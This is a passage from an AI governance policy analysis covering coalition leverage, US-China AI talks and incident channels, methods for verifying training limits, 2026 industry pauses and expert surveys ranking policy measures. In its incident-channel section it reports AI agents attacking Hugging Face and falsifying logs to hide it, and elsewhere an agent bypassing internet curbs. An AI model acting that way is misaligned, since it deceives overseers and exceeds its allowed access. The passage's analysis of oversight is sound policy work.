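- Hardware: the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could restrict chipmaking equipment or memory.

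Withholding customers is the most practical threat because the EU already has a law for it. Withholding hardware would hurt developers more, but it would also invite the strongest American retaliation and cost the members' own companies a lot of money.

The size of coalition needed depends on how expensive its demands are. In this invented example, a developer earns the following yearly profits in five markets and would lose them if it refused to comply:

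| Market | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| EU | $3 billion |
| Japan | $1 billion |
| UK | $1 billion |
| Canada | $0.5 billion |
| South Korea | $0.5 billion |

If compliance costs $100 million a year, the EU can secure it alone. If the coalition demands a slowdown that costs the developer $5.2 billion a year, all five members together can succeed, since the developer would lose $6 billion by refusing. The coalition fails if Japan or the UK leaves, because the developer would then lose only $5 billion by refusing.

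Canada could leave without changing the outcome, since $5.5 billion would remain. It would get the safety benefit without the cost, and might also win a better trade deal with Washington. But South Korea could reason the same way, and if both left, the coalition would fail.

The United States can offer lower tariffs, chips or early access to new models to a country that leaves. Japan, South Korea and the UK already belong to Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition. The United States can also make threats. Its June 2026 export order against Anthropic cut off access for foreigners everywhere, including in allied countries, so a government that angered the administration could lose the models that its hospitals and banks use to defend their networks.

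Members also disagree about what they want. Japan has chosen to promote AI with few binding rules, and France and Canada have their own developers to protect. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, warned that coordination among a few Silicon Valley companies could lead to regulatory capture, according to CityNews. He wants a wider group to set the rules and thinks those rules should cover current technology and what is foreseeable soon. A coalition focused on superintelligence might lose his support and perhaps the Canadian government's.

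One partial solution is to make the rules take effect only once enough countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed at least 55 countries, including rich countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. This protects early members from acting alone, but countries can still leave later, as Canada did in 2011.

Just Security argues that middle powers have little control over the most extreme risk from artificial general intelligence. This is largely true as long as models are trained in American data centres and the US government opposes limits. A coalition is more likely to succeed with demands that are easier to meet, such as secure test environments or prompt incident reports, which would also reduce the danger from models that have not yet been released. American developers could meet these demands without falling noticeably behind China,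 and Congress could help by authorising CAISI to share incident reports and test results with allied institutes.

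## Agreements with China and how they could be verified

Middle powers have little control over frontier training because most of it happens in the United States and China. An agreement between those two countries would cover nearly every frontier developer. The two governments have begun with talks and a plan to warn each other about AI incidents. Some researchers and company leaders want a joint slowdown, which would require much better ways for each side to verify that the other is keeping its promises.

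### Four levels of ambition

| Agreement | What both countries gain | What cheating would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack | Staying silent, or calling an attack an accident |
| Shared information on large data centres | A better picture of the other side's capacity, and practice at checking it | Leaving out a site or undercounting its chips |
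| Limits on specific dangerous work | Less risk from work that neither wants the other to do | Doing the work under another name |
| Joint slowdown or halt | Time to make AI systems safe without losing ground to each other | Training in secret, at hidden sites or declared ones |

An agreement needs stronger verification the more each side has to give up. If China broke an agreement to report incidents, the United States would be no worse off than it is today. But the United States could lose its lead if it halted development while China continued in secret.

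The two countries would also gain unequally from agreements. American companies announce many of their large data centres, so Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from an exchange of information, and Beijing might want something in return. The catch-up formula implies that the American lead would stay the same if both countries slowed to the same pace, which would suit Washington better than Beijing.

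### What the two governments have agreed

The 2026 AI talks between the US and China grew out of trade talks. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led what the Chinese commerce ministry called a first dialogue on AI, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report from the Chinese state broadcaster's 央视新闻. It was the first under the trade mechanism, but officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

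Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later in September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks are about systems far more capable than people.

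Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while Trump rejects global control. The two governments do agree on some of the dangers. Bessent said that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

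On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods could help both countries find dangerous models, but a government may not want to share its best tests because they can reveal which weapons it worries about.

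Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted moderate safety regulation (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Neither leader announced any specific rules.

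Bessent described one understanding, on military AI, in a television interview the next day. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first standard but probably not the second.

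VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the summit. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. The understanding would be very hard to verify, since an army could remove the human approval step by changing its software. Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise has no verification either, but both countries have an obvious interest in keeping it.

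It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. Officials had set it for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but as of early December there seemed to be no public report that it had happened or been cancelled. The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen, which the governments may count as the exchange they promised. According to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險*, Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

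### Making an incident channel work

If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and have to decide quickly whether it was deliberate. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. He considers a hotline a step in the right direction.

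The September agreement leaves most details open. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not give a starting date or say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

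Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country first needs a law or rule requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to do it (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and this requirement would cover some AI failures. The United States has no equivalent federal rule for frontier developers, though the FRONTIER Act would create one.

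Reporting rules help only once a company knows what its models have done. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing before then. Staff on the channel therefore need to be able to ask questions as well as give warnings, and Chinese officials would need to accept "we don't know yet" as an honest answer.

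The evidence may also be unreliable. VOA reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. A government could unknowingly pass on false records, or it could lie and blame a deliberate attack on a runaway agent.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the state-media account 玉渊谭天, also calls for firmer rules. It proposes that the US and China first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggests that California could build trust with China before the federal government does. California already receives incident reports from developers, but a state's promises to a foreign government would have limited legal force.

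A channel also fails if one side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023. Triolo thinks an AI channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protected the sensitive information they received. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, which would reduce the risk of a subordinate ignoring the call for political reasons.

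### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to having the outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

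These responses were not an agreement to slow down. Altman's specific promise was about evaluators, who would improve oversight but not limit training. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). American companies that agreed among themselves to limit development might break antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's approval.

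Trump rejected the idea within days. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). His comments after Shenzhen were milder, but he still ruled out regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports.

In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. He asked researchers to depart from the industry's "default path". VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and went further, calling for a pause in advanced AI development before 2027.

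Several companies paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the summer pauses. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers the later OpenAI pause.

| Company | What it paused | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
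| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Most work in which its most capable models use software tools | From late September, until it had better safeguards |

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). These decisions show that a company can stop valuable work when its own tests raise safety concerns. They are weak evidence that companies would accept a long slowdown, because most of the pauses were short and each company chose its own terms. The public also had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what had stopped.

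Competition limits the safety measures a company will take alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A binding agreement that covered both Chinese and American developers would remove much of this problem.

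### How verification would work

Marsh describes two ways to cheat on an agreement to limit training. A country could hide chips from the other side, or it could train forbidden models on chips it had declared. Finding hidden chips requires good records and surveillance. Catching misuse of declared chips requires some way to see what the chips are doing.

**A chip registry** is a database of every AI chip above a certain performance level, with its location and owner. Marsh thinks the United States could start one without China's help. Officials could collect much of the American data under the Defense Production Act, if Congress has kept the relevant power in force, and intelligence agencies could look for chips abroad. The two countries could later compare their lists.

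Registry officials could check their list of chips against production, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The number of chips made, minus the number destroyed, should equal the number inspectors can find. TSMC's and Nvidia's sales records would help count American chips, though smuggling leaves gaps in those records. Chips from SMIC are harder to count because outsiders cannot see its production records.

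**Satellites and power monitoring** can find large sites that a country has not declared. Data centres need cooling equipment that shows up in ordinary satellite images, and they give off heat that infrared sensors can measure. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and public permits to estimate the size of large data centres.

Power use also gives some evidence of what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange data. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, it reported that this could make a data centre's power use jump by tens of megawatts. Serving ordinary users usually draws power more smoothly and follows the time of day. An operator could disguise training with batteries or meaningless calculations, so an unusual pattern is a reason to inspect a site rather than proof of cheating.

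**Inspections** let officials count chips, examine the cables between them and check records against what they find. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of missile sites under a 1987 treaty, so rival powers can agree to them. A data centre is harder to inspect than a missile site because the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. Inspectors might also steal model weights or learn how to attack the site, so both countries would want strict limits on what inspectors could bring in and take out.

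**On-chip mechanisms** use the chips themselves to produce evidence. The Chip Security Act would require location or inventory tracking, but verifying a training limit requires a record of how the chips were used. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it holds. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints matched those records.

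Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips took part in forbidden training, and inspectors examined n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a country used 10,000 of its million declared chips to cheat, so f is 0.01. A random check of 300 chips would find at least one of them with a probability of about 95%:

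1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The calculation assumes that the fingerprints are genuine. Nvidia's H100 can already produce a signed report that its firmware is authentic, which cloud customers use to protect their data. Protecting a chip from a government that owns it and has years to take it apart is much harder. Each country would also need to trust chips designed by the other.

**Inference-only data centres** could run finished models from an approved list but could not train new ones. Marsh expects AI companies to lobby hard against any deal that makes them unplug their chips, because they would lose most of their revenue. Inference-only data centres would let them keep serving customers. He proposes that the government pay for working prototypes, test them in small American data centres, and then require new data centres to be ready for quick conversion. If a deal were reached, an agency would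 need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

Engineers could help enforce a limit on large training runs by, for example, cutting the fast connections between groups of chips, which those runs need but serving customers mostly does not. Auditors could also rerun a random sample of requests to check that the answers came from an approved model.

The line between inference and training is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer uses the successful ones to improve it. An inference-only data centre could produce those attempts, and someone could carry them to a smaller hidden site for training. Approved models could also help researchers find better algorithms. An agreement to stop AI progress completely would therefore have to limit some uses of existing models too.

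| Method | Best use | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Finding missing chips | Possible now for most American-made chips; weak for Chinese ones |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Finding large undeclared sites | In use, but easier to fool at small sites |
| Inspections | Checking declared sites | Proven for nuclear weapons, untried for AI agreements |
| On-chip mechanisms | Checking how declared chips are used | Location tracking is available; tamper-proof records need research |
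| Inference-only data centres | Allowing business to continue during a training halt | Proposal stage, with no proven large-scale system |

Shared information on data centres would need only the methods in the first three rows. A long training halt would probably need all five.

### How small a hidden cluster could matter

Suppose a country hides 10,000 chips similar to the H100. Each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the country runs them for six months, or about 15.8 million seconds:

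10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 1.58 × 10⁷ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations

This is below 10²⁶, the usual threshold in US bills. The cluster would pass that threshold after about nine and a half months. Reaching it in six months would take about 16,000 chips, or about 7,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

A registry would have to detect stockpiles smaller than that, because a cheater could reach 10²⁶ operations with 8,000 H100s in a year or 4,000 in two years. Developers in a race rarely want to train for that long, since their model would be out of date when they finished. During a halt, other developers' models would not improve, so a slow training run would be more worthwhile.

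The 16,000 chips needed for the six-month run are about 0.09% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If China had 15% of the world total, or about 2.6 million, a Chinese registry that missed one chip in 160 could overlook enough for the run. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone was 140,000, almost nine times as many. A registry could not rule out a secret run of this size until much of the uncertainty about past smuggling was resolved.

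Satellites might not help much with verification either, because a country could hide a cluster of AI chips at a large industrial site. A cluster of 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 20 megawatts before cooling, while an electric steelworks can draw more than 100 megawatts.

Whether intelligence agencies could detect a secret training run depends on which models the agreement is meant to prevent. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations, a six-month run needs 160,000 chips and about 200 megawatts, and agencies would have a much better chance of finding the site than they would with a smaller run. But a country could also cheat by starting from an existing model, which would require only enough computing power to improve it. Negotiators would therefore need a good estimate of how much computing power it takes to produce a dangerous model, which nobody has.

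### The sceptics' case

Many experts doubt that the United States and China will agree to anything ambitious. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reports that Chris McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he accepts that talks could help both sides understand the risks.

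Distrust is an obstacle. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Supporters of an agreement reply that verification is meant for rivals who distrust each other. That reply is convincing for data-centre inspections, but less so for promises that neither side can check, such as the one on military AI.

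A country could sign an agreement and then break it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention had no inspection system, and the secret Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. Verification makes cheating riskier but cannot rule it out. Western intelligence agencies found Iran's underground uranium plant at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009, but construction was already well under way.

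An agreement can tolerate some secret work if the other side would find it in time to respond. Suppose a hidden cluster needs nine months to train a dangerous model and inspectors usually find such sites within four. The other country could then resume its own development before the model was finished. If inspectors took two years to find a site, the agreement would mostly protect a country that cheated, because it could finish training before it was caught.

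AI's military value gives both governments a reason to keep developing it. Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent insists that the United States must stay ahead. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. A limit on the largest training runs would not affect many military uses, since software that steers a drone needs far less compute than a frontier model. Generals would be much harder to persuade to give up superintelligence if they thought they could control it, because they would have more to gain by cheating on an agreement than if they expected to lose control.

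Better algorithms are a more lasting difficulty. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that continued during an agreement, a hidden cluster could shrink each year and still train an equally capable model. Negotiators could regularly lower the legal compute threshold, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites. Negotiators could also restrict research on algorithms, but research is much harder to monitor than chips, and the restrictions would affect a lot of harmless work.

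Better algorithms also strengthen Marsh's argument that delay makes verification harder. The table assumes that the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms keep improving at Epoch AI's estimated rate. It starts from the 16,000 chips that could perform 10²⁶ operations in six months.

| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed for the same model | World total | Share a cheat must hide |
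|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 17 million | 0.09% |
| 1 | 5,600 | 56 million | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 186 million | 0.001% |

The last row is uncertain because growth may slow, but the direction is clear. One advantage of delay is that engineers would have more time to develop tamper-proof chips and inference-only equipment. But they could do that work while the governments negotiated, and a registry started now would record chips before their owners could hide them.

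US chip controls may make this problem worse. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that American chips would still provide about 65% of China's AI compute at the end of 2027, nearly half of it from chips rented abroad, according to HK01. The US government can demand records from data centres in Malaysia or Singapore as a condition of supplying them with chips. If the November rule pushes Chinese developers out of those data centres and onto Huawei chips at home, the developers will have less compute, but American officials will find it harder to count.

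## How experts and advocates rank the measures

Few people have ranked the main policy measures against one another. Most have instead listed the measures they favour or asked a panel to rate them, and the panels seem to contradict each other on mandatory audits.

### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser published twelve US policy ideas that he tentatively thought would reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes as a major funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser spoke only for himself and listed the ideas in no particular order. He warned that none had received enough scrutiny and that any might do more harm than good. He thinks the United States generally over-regulates, but he made an exception for AI.

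| Idea | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | None in force; Commerce restricted Anthropic's models for 18 days in June |
| Security features on advanced chips | The Chip Security Act, on location or inventory tracking, may pass with the defence bill |
| Tracking chips and licensing large clusters | No registry or licence; Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in 2025 |
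| Licences to develop frontier models | None; the FRONTIER Act would only register large developers |
| Security requirements for frontier models | Required in the EU; the FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish their plans |
| Safety tests, some by outside auditors | Required in the EU; Illinois has legislated for audits; federal bill pending |
| Funding for research on alignment, interpretability (how models work inside) and evaluation | Recommended in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan |
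| Funding for defensive security research | The same plan called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use |
| Antitrust exemption for work on safety | No statute |
| Incident reporting | In force in California and the EU, and in New York from 1 January; federal bills pending |
| Clearer liability for harm | No federal statute; Democrats plan bills for 2027 |
| Ways to shut down clusters and training runs quickly | The AI Kill Switch Act would require them for models, but lapses on 3 January unless it passes |

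None of the twelve ideas is a lasting federal requirement, although about half appear in some form in bills before Congress. Those that have advanced furthest involve getting information from companies. Licensing has made almost no progress, and Muehlhauser thought several other ideas depended on it. He argued that a developer with an undeclared cluster could evade most other rules, and that officials cannot easily impose security requirements on projects they don't know about. The FRONTIER Act's register of large developers would fill a small part of that gap.

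He wanted limits on remote access to models as well as on their weights, because a rival could use that access for distillation. This was one of his less prominent points, but it looks better now than it did in 2023, because US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation in September 2026.

Muehlhauser also warned that a badly targeted research fund could speed up AI capabilities more than safety. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to address this risk in *Expert Survey* by asking specialists which reliability and security research deserves priority.

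### Surveys that favour outside scrutiny

Rethink Priorities, a research group, ran an early survey for Open Philanthropy in October and November 2022. It invited 229 people it believed knew about AI governance and cared about humanity's long-term future, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are narrower than reducing AI risk but broader than a single project. The public announcement, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, describes the method but not the rankings, which are in a separate report with conditions on sharing. The answers would be dated anyway, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November.

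*New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported the views of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The experts overwhelmingly supported outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and risk assessments before release. But they were asked what companies should do, and an expert who wants companies to hire auditors may not want a law requiring it.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) came closer to ranking measures. The researchers invited 303 experts, and 76 replied. Each rated 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and discrimination. The table shows the eight measures the paper highlights, with the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

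| Measure | Respondents who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and shared security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside checks on how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Stronger risk management inside companies | 59–79% |
| Filtering what users ask and what models answer | 51–84% |
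| Risk limits set by outsiders that trigger a halt | 51–78% |

Respondents also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, and almost two-thirds included outside audits. In their written comments, though, some pointed out that evaluators have no standard methods and that audits may miss slow or complicated risks. One worried that officials would receive more incident reports than they could use.

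The sample probably leans towards regulation. Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, and several of the researchers worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. The four risks did not include loss of control, so the ratings are weaker evidence about measures meant to prevent it.

### RAND's more sceptical panel

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a very different result. In January and February 2025, the researchers, from the think tank RAND, questioned 24 US-based experts using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, and could see the group's reasoning and change their minds. They judged 11 categories of law and policy by how much each would encourage developers to reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

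The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising categories. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They became more doubtful that most categories were feasible as the rounds went on. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

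Much of the disagreement between the RAND panel and the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues comes from their different assumptions. Uuk's respondents had to assume that the law already required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised them. Nearly all (98%) thought outside audits were feasible, which meant technically possible. The RAND panel was judging the prospects of American law a few weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Someone who believes that audits would work under a good regulator, but that Washington will not create one, could agree with both groups.

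That doesn't explain everything, because the RAND panel was also unsure whether most of the categories were desirable. That doubt is reasonable, because a company that must pass an audit has a reason to satisfy the auditor, but less reason to look for flaws than if it were rewarded for finding them. The panel also had only 24 people, so a few different members might have changed the order.

### RAND's forecast after 2026

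It is too early to say the RAND panel was wrong about Congress, since the shorter of its two horizons runs to 2030. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. The panel's preference for states and voluntary measures has also held up fairly well. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws, and six companies have signed the White House Accord.

The panel's pessimism about mandatory audits looks less sound. The Illinois legislature voted for them within about 16 months of the panel's last round. Two House members from opposite parties have proposed requiring them nationwide, and the companies that signed the accord accepted an outside auditor in principle. The break-ins of summer 2026 and the November election changed the politics in ways the panel could hardly have predicted in early 2025. A federal audit law still has to survive a filibuster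 and a possible veto, so it may fail.

Romanosky and colleagues suggest that policymakers concentrate on promising steps that do not need the federal government. The weakness of this advice is that Congress can preempt state laws, such as an audit law, so even advocates who work entirely in state capitals need someone in Washington.

### Which risks experts worry about most

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the surveys, ranked risks rather than policies. It reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but had no say in the analysis. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons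 and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information.

The panel estimated that, if governments and companies took no further precautions, dangerous capabilities would have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and competition a 16.6% chance. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. A financial loss equal to the damage from Hurricane Katrina, about $125 billion, would therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

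The numbers are hard to take literally. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks overlap, so the panel's answers do not imply a figure that high. An AI-designed pathogen, for instance, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. But the overall chance cannot be lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not measured frequencies. The figures are more useful for comparing risks than for deciding how worried to be.

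The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentrated power. Competition was not among them, so the experts apparently thought modest steps could ease it somewhat. Concentrated power remained above 10% even with precautions, which is a reason to be careful about who controls any new power to stop a model.

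In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts assigned most of the responsibility for reducing these risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the public were the most exposed. The paper concludes that competition makes voluntary action insufficient, which appears to contradict RAND's panel. But the MIT experts never compared voluntary standards with mandatory ones, so this conclusion is the paper's inference. It also concerns what is needed more than what could pass.

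### What advocates put first

| Group | First priority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and audit groups | Incident reports, audits and binding federal standards | Officials cannot act on dangers they do not know about |
| Supporters of a halt | A ban or treaty on superintelligence | Nobody knows how to control it |
| Export-control advocates | Limits on chips and chipmaking equipment | The United States must keep its lead |
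| Frontier developers | Transparency and testing under federal law | They want predictable rules and public trust |
| Opponents of strict rules | One light national framework that displaces state laws | Varying state laws would slow innovation |

Groups that favour transparency usually want more than reporting requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants binding government standards. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a roadmap that, according to Lau and colleagues, combines mandatory incident reports with liability rules and government authority to halt dangerous deployments. Reporting requirements come first partly because more lawmakers will vote for them.

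Supporters of a halt think better information about a race to superintelligence would not make the race safe. They include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, divides the field into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* One camp wants to race to superintelligence safely, usually because its members think somebody will build it anyway, and the other does not want to race at all.

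*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls this division counterproductive. Others in the debate group people by each person's view of what is achievable. Many who work on making superintelligence safe would welcome a halt but think it nearly impossible. Many who campaign for a halt think building superintelligence safely during a race is just as unlikely. If so, the two camps disagree more about what is feasible than about what is desirable, much as the two expert panels did about audits.

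Export-control advocates such as Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi mostly want to preserve the US lead over China. They may support the same chip bill as people who fear losing control of AI, but the two groups could disagree about a treaty. A treaty needs Chinese cooperation, and some of its supporters would give up part of the US lead in exchange for that cooperation.

Frontier developers disagree about the measures. Anthropic wants a judge to approve any emergency suspension, OpenAI would let CAISI test models but not block them, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Each position leaves the developer a lot of control over its own releases, so it is reasonable to discount developers' support for a measure unless the measure would significantly burden them.

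Opponents of strict rules rarely say they want no rules. Zac Moffatt, a strategist for Leading the Future, the largest political network on this side, told Fox News that it backs candidates who see "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI" (Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, on the other side, also wants national rules, but the two sides disagree about how demanding those rules should be and whether states could go further.

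### Small steps or large ones

Michael Dickens, whom Rethink Priorities commissioned to look for neglected work on AI, thinks a moratorium on frontier development would do the most to prevent human extinction. He thinks AGI may be only a few years away, so he wants people to draft bills that would be enough on their own to prevent extinction.

Dickens nevertheless sees little harm in passing weaker laws first. He briefly reviewed historical cases and concluded that weak regulation leads to strong regulation more often than not. The first environmental laws, for example, were weak, and later ones strengthened them. He also found cases in which the first law seemed to end the demand for more. This evidence is fairly thin because he wrote his whole report in three months and has no background in policy.

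In a more recent case, California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, an ambitious frontier AI bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the same sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, got the narrower SB 53 signed into law. New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act then built on SB 53. The small step led to larger ones, but the failed bill may also have helped by making SB 53 look moderate.

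A simple calculation shows how much a weak law would have to damage the prospects of a strong one before it became a mistake. Suppose a strong law is worth 10 points and a weak one 2. If advocates hold out for the strong law, it has a 30% chance of passing and an expected value of 3. If they pass the weak law first, and the strong one later replaces it with probability q, the expected value is:

2 + 8q

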